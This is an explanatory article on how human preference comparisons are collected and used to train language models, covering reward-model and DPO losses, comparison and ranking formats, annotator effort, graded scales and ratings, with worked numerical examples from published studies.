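# Human Preference Comparisons for Training Language Models: Format, Annotators, Prompts and Dataset Size

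## What a preference pair is and how it trains a model

A preference comparison records which of two or more responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers of language models collect thousands of these comparisons and train on them, usually late in the making of a chat assistant. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining) and to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The comparisons add information about which of the model's own answers people prefer. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

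In an early large example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained models on such data. Human judges preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

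### One record, from prompt to stored triple

Suppose a developer wants a model to explain things well to children. The developer runs the model twice on one of its prompts, "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky turns red at sunset." The model picks each word partly at random, so the two responses differ. An annotator reads both and clicks on the one that a ten-year-old could follow. The software then stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

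| Field | Stored text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky turns red at sunset. |
| Chosen response | In the evening, sunlight has to cross much more air to reach you. The air bounces the blue light away and lets most of the red through. |
| Rejected response | Rayleigh scattering varies inversely with the fourth power of wavelength, so the longer optical path at sunset attenuates short wavelengths. |

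A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of them marked as preferred. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines preference data as a collection of these triples. If the comparison comes in the middle of a conversation, everything before the two responses counts as the prompt. An annotator who ranks more than two responses produces several pairs at once.

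The triple does not record why the annotator preferred one response or whether the choice was easy. Both explanations above are correct, for example, but the triple does not show that the annotator chose one because it was simpler. Some interfaces collect part of this information, but the standard training methods use only the three texts.

### From choices to scores

A pile of choices is not yet something a model can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, sets it out, every item has a hidden strength $p$, a positive number, and the chance that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ is $i$'s share of their combined strength:

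$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so it is convenient to write each strength as $p = e^{r}$ and to work with the score $r$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the simple sunset explanation has a score of 2 and the technical one a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will choose the simple explanation 73% of the time.

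Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, even if the amount differs between prompts. The comparisons alone therefore don't establish that a response scoring 2 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 1 on another.

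The model also greatly simplifies preferences, because everything that might make a response good (accuracy, tone, length, tact) has to fit into one number. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, points out that people's preferences on complicated matters can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce.

A reward model is a network that supplies these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They then fit it by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its parameters until the choices in the dataset are as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. The probability of many independent choices is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum.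 For a single pair, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response to prompt $x$, what remains is the reward-model loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Training lowers the average loss over the whole dataset. In the sunset example the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the annotator had clicked on the technical explanation instead, the scores would be the same, but the chosen response would be the one with the score of 1. The difference would then be $-1$, the predicted probability of the recorded choice would be 0.27, and the loss would be 1.31. The table gives the same calculation for other score differences.

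| Score gap | Predicted chance that the higher-scored response wins | Loss if it does | Loss if the other one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each record adjusts the two scores with a weight equal to one minus the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. When the scores differ by 1, a choice of the higher-scored response widens the gap with a weight of 0.27, and a choice of the lower-scored response narrows it with a weight of 0.73. When they differ by 4, the weight for the unexpected choice is about 55 times the weight for the expected one.

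This behaviour is sensible if people really do differ. When 73 annotators in 100 choose the simple explanation and 27 the technical one, the gap settles at 1, where the two sets of pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73). The result is the same if the 27 misread the task, because the loss function doesn't distinguish a minority taste from label noise. In both cases the reward model ends up with a smaller gap than unanimous choices would have produced.

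### From scores to a better policy

The reward model then judges responses in place of the annotators. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model can score far more responses than annotators could read.

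Left alone, the procedure would drift. The reward model has learned from responses of a particular kind, and its scores are reliable only near them. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, also called the reference model and written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Stiennon and colleagues gave each response the reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

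in which $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets how much divergence costs. Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If the policy has become a thousand times more likely than the starting model to write some response, the logarithm is 6.9, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 that response loses 0.69 points. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's responses close to those on which the reward model trained.

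The best possible policy under this trade-off has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two sunset explanations, with scores of 2 and 1, a $\beta$ of 1 multiplies the odds of the simple one against the technical one by 2.7, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000. A low $\beta$, which annotators never see, can therefore turn a modest preference among them into near-certainty in the trained model.

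### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same triples and skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy so that the score stands alone on one side:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

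$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves the probability of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order affect each update more than pairs it already has right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

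DPO is simpler to run, but in its basic form the policy learns only from the responses in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score new ones. The source of the dataset's responses is therefore important. Preference data are on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained or a close predecessor. Reinforcement-learning researchers reserve the term for data from the very latest version of the policy, but Lambert explains that for preference data it covers the current family of models. Different models phrase things differently, and a comparison between two responses that the policy would never write teaches it little about the ones it does write. When Rafailov and colleagues had to use pairs from a model they did not have, they first trained their reference model to imitate the chosen responses, to reduce the mismatch.

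### Why people compare, and what "chosen" means

For supervised fine-tuning, developers ask people to write ideal answers. In the later stage, people compare answers instead, which is easier than writing them. Someone who could not explain scattering to a child can still tell which of two explanations does it better. Stiennon and colleagues also note that a model trained to imitate human text gets no signal that inventing a fact is a worse error than choosing an odd synonym.

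Annotators can choose between two responses without sharing a scale. Scoring responses from 1 to 5 would also spare them from writing responses themselves, but one annotator's 4 may be another's 3. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons rather than scores for training. Lambert reports that training on relative judgements is still common, and that ratings are mostly kept as additional information.

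"Chosen" means only that the annotator preferred a response to the alternative on the screen. Suppose one response to the sunset prompt says, falsely, that the sun cools down in the evening, and the other is a recipe for soup. A reasonable annotator chooses the false explanation, and the record looks exactly like the earlier one. Lambert notes that models can still learn from pairs in which both responses are wrong, or both right, provided the choice is sound. They learn from how the two responses differ, so the soup pair teaches the policy to stay on the subject but not to explain sunsets correctly.

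### Where comparisons come from in 2025 and 2026

Paid annotators, mostly hired through specialist vendors, remain a main source of preference comparisons. According to Lambert, a small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

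Users of chat products supply comparisons without pay. Visitors to the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) see two answers and choose the better one, and ChatGPT has sometimes shown its users two responses side by side. Depending on the product, a company may train on these choices or only use them to evaluate its models.

A third method replaces the person with an AI judge, a language model that reads both responses and picks one, often using a written rubric. According to Lambert, many teams new to the field skip human data and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models because collecting human comparisons is costly and laborious.

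When a program can check the answer, nobody needs to judge the responses. In mathematics, a correct solution becomes the chosen response and an incorrect one the rejected. For instructions such as "start each sentence with the letter g", a developer can run the model once with the constraint and once without it, then store the compliant response as chosen. The stored prompt has to include the constraint, or the pair makes no sense. The sunset prompt and most requests for advice or explanation can't be checked this way.

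The leading developers mostly keep secret how they combine these sources. Since August 2026 the European Union has enforced a rule that providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, but the summaries confirm little more than that preference data are still in use. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for its model Claude Opus 5, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" and gives no count of comparisons. The model's system card adds that Anthropic engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists "human-preference data" without giving its size or how it was collected. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) does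 not mention preference comparisons, though it covers data from vendors, experienced professionals and ChatGPT users. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades these summaries, and none of those it has evaluated from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta has received more than a C+ for transparency.

Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all of its human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it. The largest recent human preference datasets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. The balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models is unknown, as is the effect of the instructions that annotators receive. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later took them down. Lambert observes that outsiders cannot check whether current commercial models reflect what their annotators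 were told to prefer.

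## Comparing two, three or four responses

The annotator in the sunset example saw two explanations and clicked on one. The developer could instead have run the model four times, shown the annotator all four explanations, and asked them to pick the best or rank all four by quality. Choosing the better of two responses, choosing the best of several and ranking several take different amounts of work and produce different records.

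Suppose the annotator picks explanation A out of A, B, C and D. This choice implies three pairs, A over B, A over C and A over D, but leaves the order of B, C and D unknown. A full ranking also orders B, C and D, so it yields six pairs. With $K$ responses, picking the best implies $K-1$ pairs and ranking them all implies $K(K-1)/2$.

Counting pairs overstates how much information the annotator has supplied. A better measure is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of four responses supplies at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so a ranking supplies at most $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits.

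| Task | Possible answers | Pairs implied | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of three | 3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Best of four | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranking of three | 6 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Ranking of nine | 362,880 | 36 | 18.5 |

Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons but fewer than six bits of information, because some comparisons follow from others. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Six separate yes-or-no answers have 64 possible combinations, but only 24 of them are consistent rankings.

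These figures are all maximums. When 73% of annotators prefer the simple sunset explanation, each click carries about 0.84 bits, because the outcome is partly predictable. The measure also does not distinguish careful answers from careless ones. An annotator who clicked at random among four responses would supply the full 2 bits per choice, even though those choices would be worthless.

### The best of four

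In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked annotators to choose the best of four responses. The model's tasks were to continue book excerpts in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They offered four responses because an annotator who has read and understood a prompt can judge several responses without repeating that work.

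Suppose the prompt is $p$ words long and each response is $r$ words. To compare a pair, an annotator reads $p + 2r$ words and provides at most 1 bit of information. Choosing the best of four requires reading $p + 4r$ words for at most 2 bits, or $p/2 + 2r$ words per bit. This halves the prompt reading per bit but leaves the response reading per bit unchanged. A full ranking of four reduces both, to about $0.22p + 0.87r$ words per bit.

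| Reading per bit, at best | Pair | Best of four | Ranking of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-word article, 100-word summaries | 1,200 words | 700 words | 305 words |
| 11-word question, 300-word answers | 611 words | 606 words | 264 words |

Showing four options nearly halves the reading for summaries of long articles, but saves almost none for a short question with long answers, such as a typical request to a chat assistant. The ranking column looks best in both rows, but it counts only one reading of each text, and someone who has to put four answers in order will reread some of them.

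Ziegler and colleagues also used the four-way format to track training progress. They put two responses from the starting model and two from the current policy into the same question. They used the answers to measure how often the current policy beat the starting model, and could also train the reward model on them.

A choice among four needs its own loss function. Ziegler and colleagues used the softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If $y_b$ is the response that the annotator picked, the loss is

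$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

(The formula in their paper lacks the minus sign.) With two responses instead of four, this is exactly the reward-model loss for a pair.

### Why three implied pairs are not three judgements

If four responses have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11, so the softmax gives the best response a 61% chance of being chosen. A developer who split the choice into pairs would instead multiply the probabilities that the best response beats each of the others, which are 73%, 88% and 88%, and get 57%.

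| Score | Chance of selection (softmax) | Product of its three pairwise chances |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 57% |
| 1 | 22% | 14% |
| 0 | 8% | 2% |
| 0 | 8% | 2% |
| Total | 100% (before rounding) | 74% |

The second column adds up to less than 100% because multiplying the probabilities assumes the contests are independent. Independent contests can leave no response that beats all three of its rivals, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These outcomes account for the missing 26%, and they cannot occur when an annotator simply picks one response from the four.

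The comparisons are also correlated because they all depend on the same annotator's impressions at the time. If the best response strikes her as especially clear, that impression helps it against all three of the others. If she misreads it, all three comparisons are wrong. Three annotators who each judged one pair would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

Splitting the choice into pairs also changes how strongly one click moves the scores. Under the softmax loss, as for a single pair, the click's weight is one minus the predicted chance of the chosen response, so it can't exceed 1. If the three pairs count separately, their weights can add up to 3. If an annotator mistakenly picks one of the responses scored 0, the softmax weight is 0.92 and the pairs' weights sum to 2.11. The mistake then has more than twice the effect when the choice is split, unless the developer divides by the number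 of pairs.

The same caution applies to statistics. *Community Alignment*, a recent dataset described below, consists of choices among four responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) expands 3,144 of its English choices into 9,432 pairs to study whether people favour responses that agree with them, but this adds no new judgements. If the three pairs from each choice were perfectly correlated, a margin of error that treated all 9,432 as independent would be too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7.

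### Pairs in 2020, rankings in 2022

Several of the same OpenAI researchers soon switched to pairs, which require more reading per bit of information. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit posts ran up to about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and summaries were at most 48. With posts and summaries of the maximum length, comparing a pair requires reading about 608 tokens per bit, while choosing among four would have required 352.

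They wanted better data than the 2019 project had produced, and they single out two changes made for that purpose: sending annotators large batches instead of collecting labels during training, and staying in close contact with them. Neither change concerned the number of options, but comparing two summaries suited the rest of their procedure. Before seeing the post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean. Then they marked how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. With four summaries, annotators would have had to write twice as much, and a scale that runs from one summary to the other can compare only two.

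For InstructGPT, OpenAI instead showed annotators four to nine responses to each prompt and asked them to rank the responses, in order to collect comparisons faster (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Half of the reward model's training prompts were no longer than 64 tokens, so reading each prompt fewer times saved little, and the gain had to come from the ranking itself. Annotators first scored each response and answered yes-or-no questions about it, then ranked all the responses. They could mark similar responses as tied, and ties produced no training pair.

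The training set held 33,207 prompts. Counting ties, four responses to each prompt would give about 199,000 pairs, and nine would give about 1.2 million. At first Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, treating each as a separate judgement. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of new ones.

They trace the problem to repetition. In a ranking of nine, every response appears in eight pairs. If the pairs are scattered through the dataset, the model trains on the same text at eight separate moments, and reward models of this kind tend to overfit when they see their data more than once. The remedy was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and make a single update from them, with the loss

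$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(c,r)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where the sum runs over every pair in the ranking and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs, $K(K-1)/2$. The division stops a ranking of nine, with its 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model no longer overfitted and predicted unseen comparisons much better. Training also took less compute, because the model processes each of nine responses only once instead of running again for each of 36 pairs. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. Training on a public dataset of rankings expanded into pairs carries the same risk of overfitting, and regrouping the pairs by prompt first would help.

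### A model for whole rankings

Averaging over pairs controls the weight of a ranking, but it still treats the pairs as separate contests. The Plackett–Luce model gives the probability of the ranking as a whole. It describes a ranking as a series of softmax choices: the annotator picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until none are left. With the responses numbered from best to worst and $r_k$ the score of the $k$-th,

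$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

In the example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first response ranks first with probability 0.61. The second then beats the remaining two with probability 0.58, and the last two are equally likely to come third, with probability 0.50 each. Multiplying these gives the full ranking a probability of about 18%, compared with 4% if all orders were equally likely. The first factor is the best-of-four formula, and for two responses the full expression reduces to Bradley–Terry.

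Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared two methods of fitting a reward model to the same rankings. One maximises the Plackett–Luce probability of each complete ranking. The other splits every ranking into pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model to them, as in InstructGPT. They proved that both methods converge on the true scores as the number of rankings $n$ grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. They also proved that the full-ranking method is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less around the true scores.

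Statistical theory predicts this result. Maximum likelihood gives the most accurate estimates from large samples when it uses the correct probability of the data, and the split version uses an incorrect one. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, the full-ranking method had the smaller error as the data grew, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine items than of four.

The proofs rely on strong assumptions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features of the response, so the model learns only the weights, whereas real reward models adjust their features during training. They also assume that annotators give complete rankings and follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly. Zhu and colleagues count rankings rather than the hours annotators spend on them, so their result concerns how to use rankings that a developer already has. It doesn't show that collecting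 rankings is a better use of annotators' time than collecting pairs.

The assumption about annotators causes problems when some of the responses are nearly identical, as responses from a single model often are. Under Plackett–Luce, the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which other responses are shown. In the sunset example, 73 of 100 annotators chose the simple explanation and 27 chose the technical one, which gave a score gap of 1. If the developer adds a near copy of the simple explanation, the model predicts that the technical explanation's share will fall to 16%. But the 27 annotators who chose the technical explanation have no reason to change their minds, and the other 73 would split about evenly between the two simple ones.

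In these best-of-three choices, each copy of the simple explanation leads the technical one by only 36.5 to 27, so a reward model trained on them predicts that the simple explanation would win a direct comparison 57% of the time. The true figure is 73%. Splitting the choices into pairs gives the same wrong answer. Splitting full rankings into pairs gives the correct figure, because the 73 who prefer the simple explanation rank both copies above the technical one. Fitting Plackett–Luce to those rankings instead gives 79%. The more efficient method is therefore not always more accurate, and a developer who expects near copies has a reason to split rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT did.

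### Four candidates made to differ

Near copies also waste the annotator's effort, since her choice between them reveals little about what she values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta built a dataset to address this problem, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and chose among four responses to each. Three responses came from a set the researchers had selected to express different values, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model.

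The analysis used two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. People within each country differed widely on both scales, but nearly all of the 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values when answering in English. These models fell in a region that covered only 41% of the human preferences.

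Sampling more responses from such models does not add much variety. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one leaned traditional for 15% of the prompts on average, and at least one leaned towards survival values for 30%. Annotators can't express a preference for values that none of the responses reflect.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues asked the model for all four responses in a single request and told it that they should "represent diverse values". The model then had its earlier responses in context as it wrote the next one. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. This method raised the two figures from 15% to 60% and from 30% to 53%, although the instruction didn't mention either value.

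They then tested whether the added variety made preferences easier to learn. The prompts came from PRISM, an earlier dataset about values. A GPT-4o judge always chose the response closer to a given value, and it also compared each trained model with the original. A score of 50% means no change. The figures below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Value to learn | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Diverse set, one model |
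|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |

Deliberately varied responses from one model worked better than independent samples from 21 models. The judge matched hand-made labels only 86% of the time on the first scale and 78% on the second, and it graded the models by the same standard it had used to label their training data. So the experiment shows that a preference becomes learnable when the candidates differ on it, but it doesn't show whether people would like the resulting models.

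The dataset that followed, *Community Alignment*, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. Annotators held conversations of two to four turns and chose the best of four responses at each turn. In the first turn, three responses came from the diverse request and one was the model's default answer. In later turns, all four were diverse. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses.

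Zhang and colleagues appear to count each choice among four as one comparison, since the median annotator made 67 of them in 26 conversations. Expanding these choices into pairs would give about 700,000 comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues also counted four-way choices, while Stiennon and colleagues counted pairs. Claims about how many comparisons a model needs are hard to interpret without knowing the unit.

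### Time, fatigue and position

Choosing the best of four responses yields more information per minute than choosing between two if it takes less than twice as long, and ranking all four does if it takes less than 4.6 times as long. These limits are generous because they assume that annotators judge the fourth response as carefully as the first.

There are reasons to doubt this. Zhu and colleagues restrict their theory to small sets because people can hold only a few items in mind, citing Saaty and Ozdemir's (2003) recommendation to compare no more than seven. InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine. Of the 19 who replied to a voluntary survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 6 agreed that the task was repetitive, 7 disagreed, and nearly all said they enjoyed it. But a satisfaction survey doesn't measure whether the quality of annotators' rankings declined over the day.

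The instructions for *Community Alignment* suggest that comparing four responses has practical difficulties. They tell annotators to read each response carefully, scroll all the way down, and note that the page has two scrollbars. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed live help by video call. Zhang and colleagues also told the model to keep its default answers short, which limits how much annotators have to read.

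Position matters more as the list grows, because an annotator in a hurry may favour the first response or never reach the last. Ziegler and colleagues shuffled the order when they compared finished models. If an annotator habitually clicks on the first response, shuffling turns the systematic error into random error, because every response has the same chance of appearing first. The individual labels remain unreliable, since a thoughtless click matches the annotator's actual preference only half the time with two responses and a quarter of the time with four.

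Showing four responses also makes careless annotators easier to catch. During training for *Community Alignment*, about 9% of the tasks were attention tests in which only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. A request for a school science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. Someone clicking at random fails such a test 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a two-option version. Zhang and colleagues removed annotators who failed twice.

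In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, Haak and Schaer (2025) simulated ranking 1,000 texts by how biased their wording was, with judges who made more mistakes when two texts were similarly biased. A pair implied by a ranked list was less useful than a pair judged directly. But three rounds of ranking the texts in groups of ten recovered the true order slightly better than 24 rounds of pairs (a rank correlation of 0.93 against 0.92), at an eighth of the estimated cost.

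That saving assumes that ranking ten texts takes as much work as five pair judgements, an estimate based mainly on how much text a language model would have to process. A person could need much longer, but the lists in this simulation would lose their advantage only if ranking ten texts took as long as judging 40 pairs. No people took part, and the aim was to order a fixed set of texts, not to train a model that must judge new ones.

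None of these works establishes which format to use. To find out, researchers would need to have comparable annotators spend the same number of paid hours on the same prompts in each format, then train a reward model on each set of labels and test it on fresh human judgements. For now, the length of the texts is the best guide. Four candidates are the better choice when documents are long and outputs are short, provided that the candidates really differ. When questions are short and answers are long, choosing the best of four has little advantage over comparing a pair, and a full ranking is worthwhile only if annotators concentrate to the end of the list.

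## Strength of preference, ties, ratings and reasons

Besides the winner, an interface can record how much better it was, how good each response is on its own, and why the annotator chose it. The table shows what one annotator might enter for the two sunset explanations, where A is the simple one and B is the technical one.

| Format | Entry | What it adds to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A | Nothing |
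| Choice with ties | A | She did not find them equal |
| Graded scale | A is much better | The size of the difference |
| Separate ratings, 1 to 5 | A: 5, B: 2 | How good each response is on its own |
| Written reason | "Both are correct, but a ten-year-old won't know what 'attenuates' means." | Why A won |

The extra detail takes extra work, and it only helps if training uses it.

### Graded scales

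In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave annotators a row of buttons ranging from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Lambert describes it as an eight-point scale and points out that an even number of steps rules out ties.

In practice, the two middle buttons served as a tie option. Bai and colleagues instructed annotators to press near the middle if the responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, and especially if both had serious problems. They then dropped every comparison at the weakest preference strength and converted the rest to binary labels with equal weight, so a strong preference counted no more than a mild one.

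Meta kept the grades. For *Llama 2* (2023), annotators had to choose one of two responses and then say whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a label that also covered "unsure"). The reward-model loss included a margin $m$ that depended on this label:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The Llama 2 team tried a small and a large set of margins. When the annotator chooses the simple sunset explanation and the score gap is 1, the loss is 0.31 and the weight is 0.27 without a margin, but adding a margin makes both depend on the label.

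| Label | Small margin | Loss | Weight | Large margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 3 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 2 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

A strong label therefore keeps pushing the scores apart after an ordinary label would have almost stopped doing so. A choice marked "unsure" counts as much as it would without a margin, whereas Bai and colleagues would have deleted it.

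The margin also stops the score gap from accurately predicting how often annotators choose each response. Suppose 73 annotators in 100 call the simple explanation significantly better, and the other 27 call the technical one negligibly better. Training without a margin produces a gap of 1, which correctly predicts that 73% will choose the simple explanation. The small margin widens the gap to about 1.8 and raises the prediction to 85%, while the large margin raises it to 97%. In Meta's tests, the scores split towards two extremes, more so with the large margin, and the Llama 2 team warned that PPO can be sensitive to such shifts.

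The margin improved accuracy only slightly. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the reward model picked the annotator's choice 62.5% of the time without a margin, 63.0% with the small margin and 62.9% with the large one. With the large margin, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.7% on pairs marked "significantly better" but fell from 54.5% to 54.3% on pairs with the weakest label. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) explores setting the margin from the reward model's own confidence, which requires no strength labels.

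### Training on ratings or on preferences

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA collected both ratings and preferences for the same responses, so that the two could be compared as training data. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. They first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Then they marked one response as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other and wrote down why. The team left out a tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice, but annotators could mark "Neither response is valid" when both were too bad to compare.

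The guidelines define each step of the scale. "Slightly better" is for matters of taste or minor differences in clarity and formatting between responses that are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. "Much better" applies when, for example, one answer is correct and the other isn't. Even with these definitions, annotators agreed only moderately on which response was better and by how much (a weighted kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

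To get one label per pair, the team averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of the pairs because even those three judgements were too far apart, and another 22% because averaging had reintroduced a tie (a score of zero). The final dataset has 7,118 pairs.

The team also proposed a different way to use strength. Their scaled loss multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, as if a "much better" pair appeared three times in the data:

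$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The scaled loss differs most from the margin loss when the reward model already scores the preferred response well above the other. With a score gap of 4 and $m$ at 3, the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.27 under the margin loss and 0.05 under the scaled loss.

The alternative to Bradley–Terry training is regression, which trains the model to predict each response's rating by minimizing the squared error. The NVIDIA team trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct both ways and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a known better response. They also tried starting Bradley–Terry training from the finished regression model.

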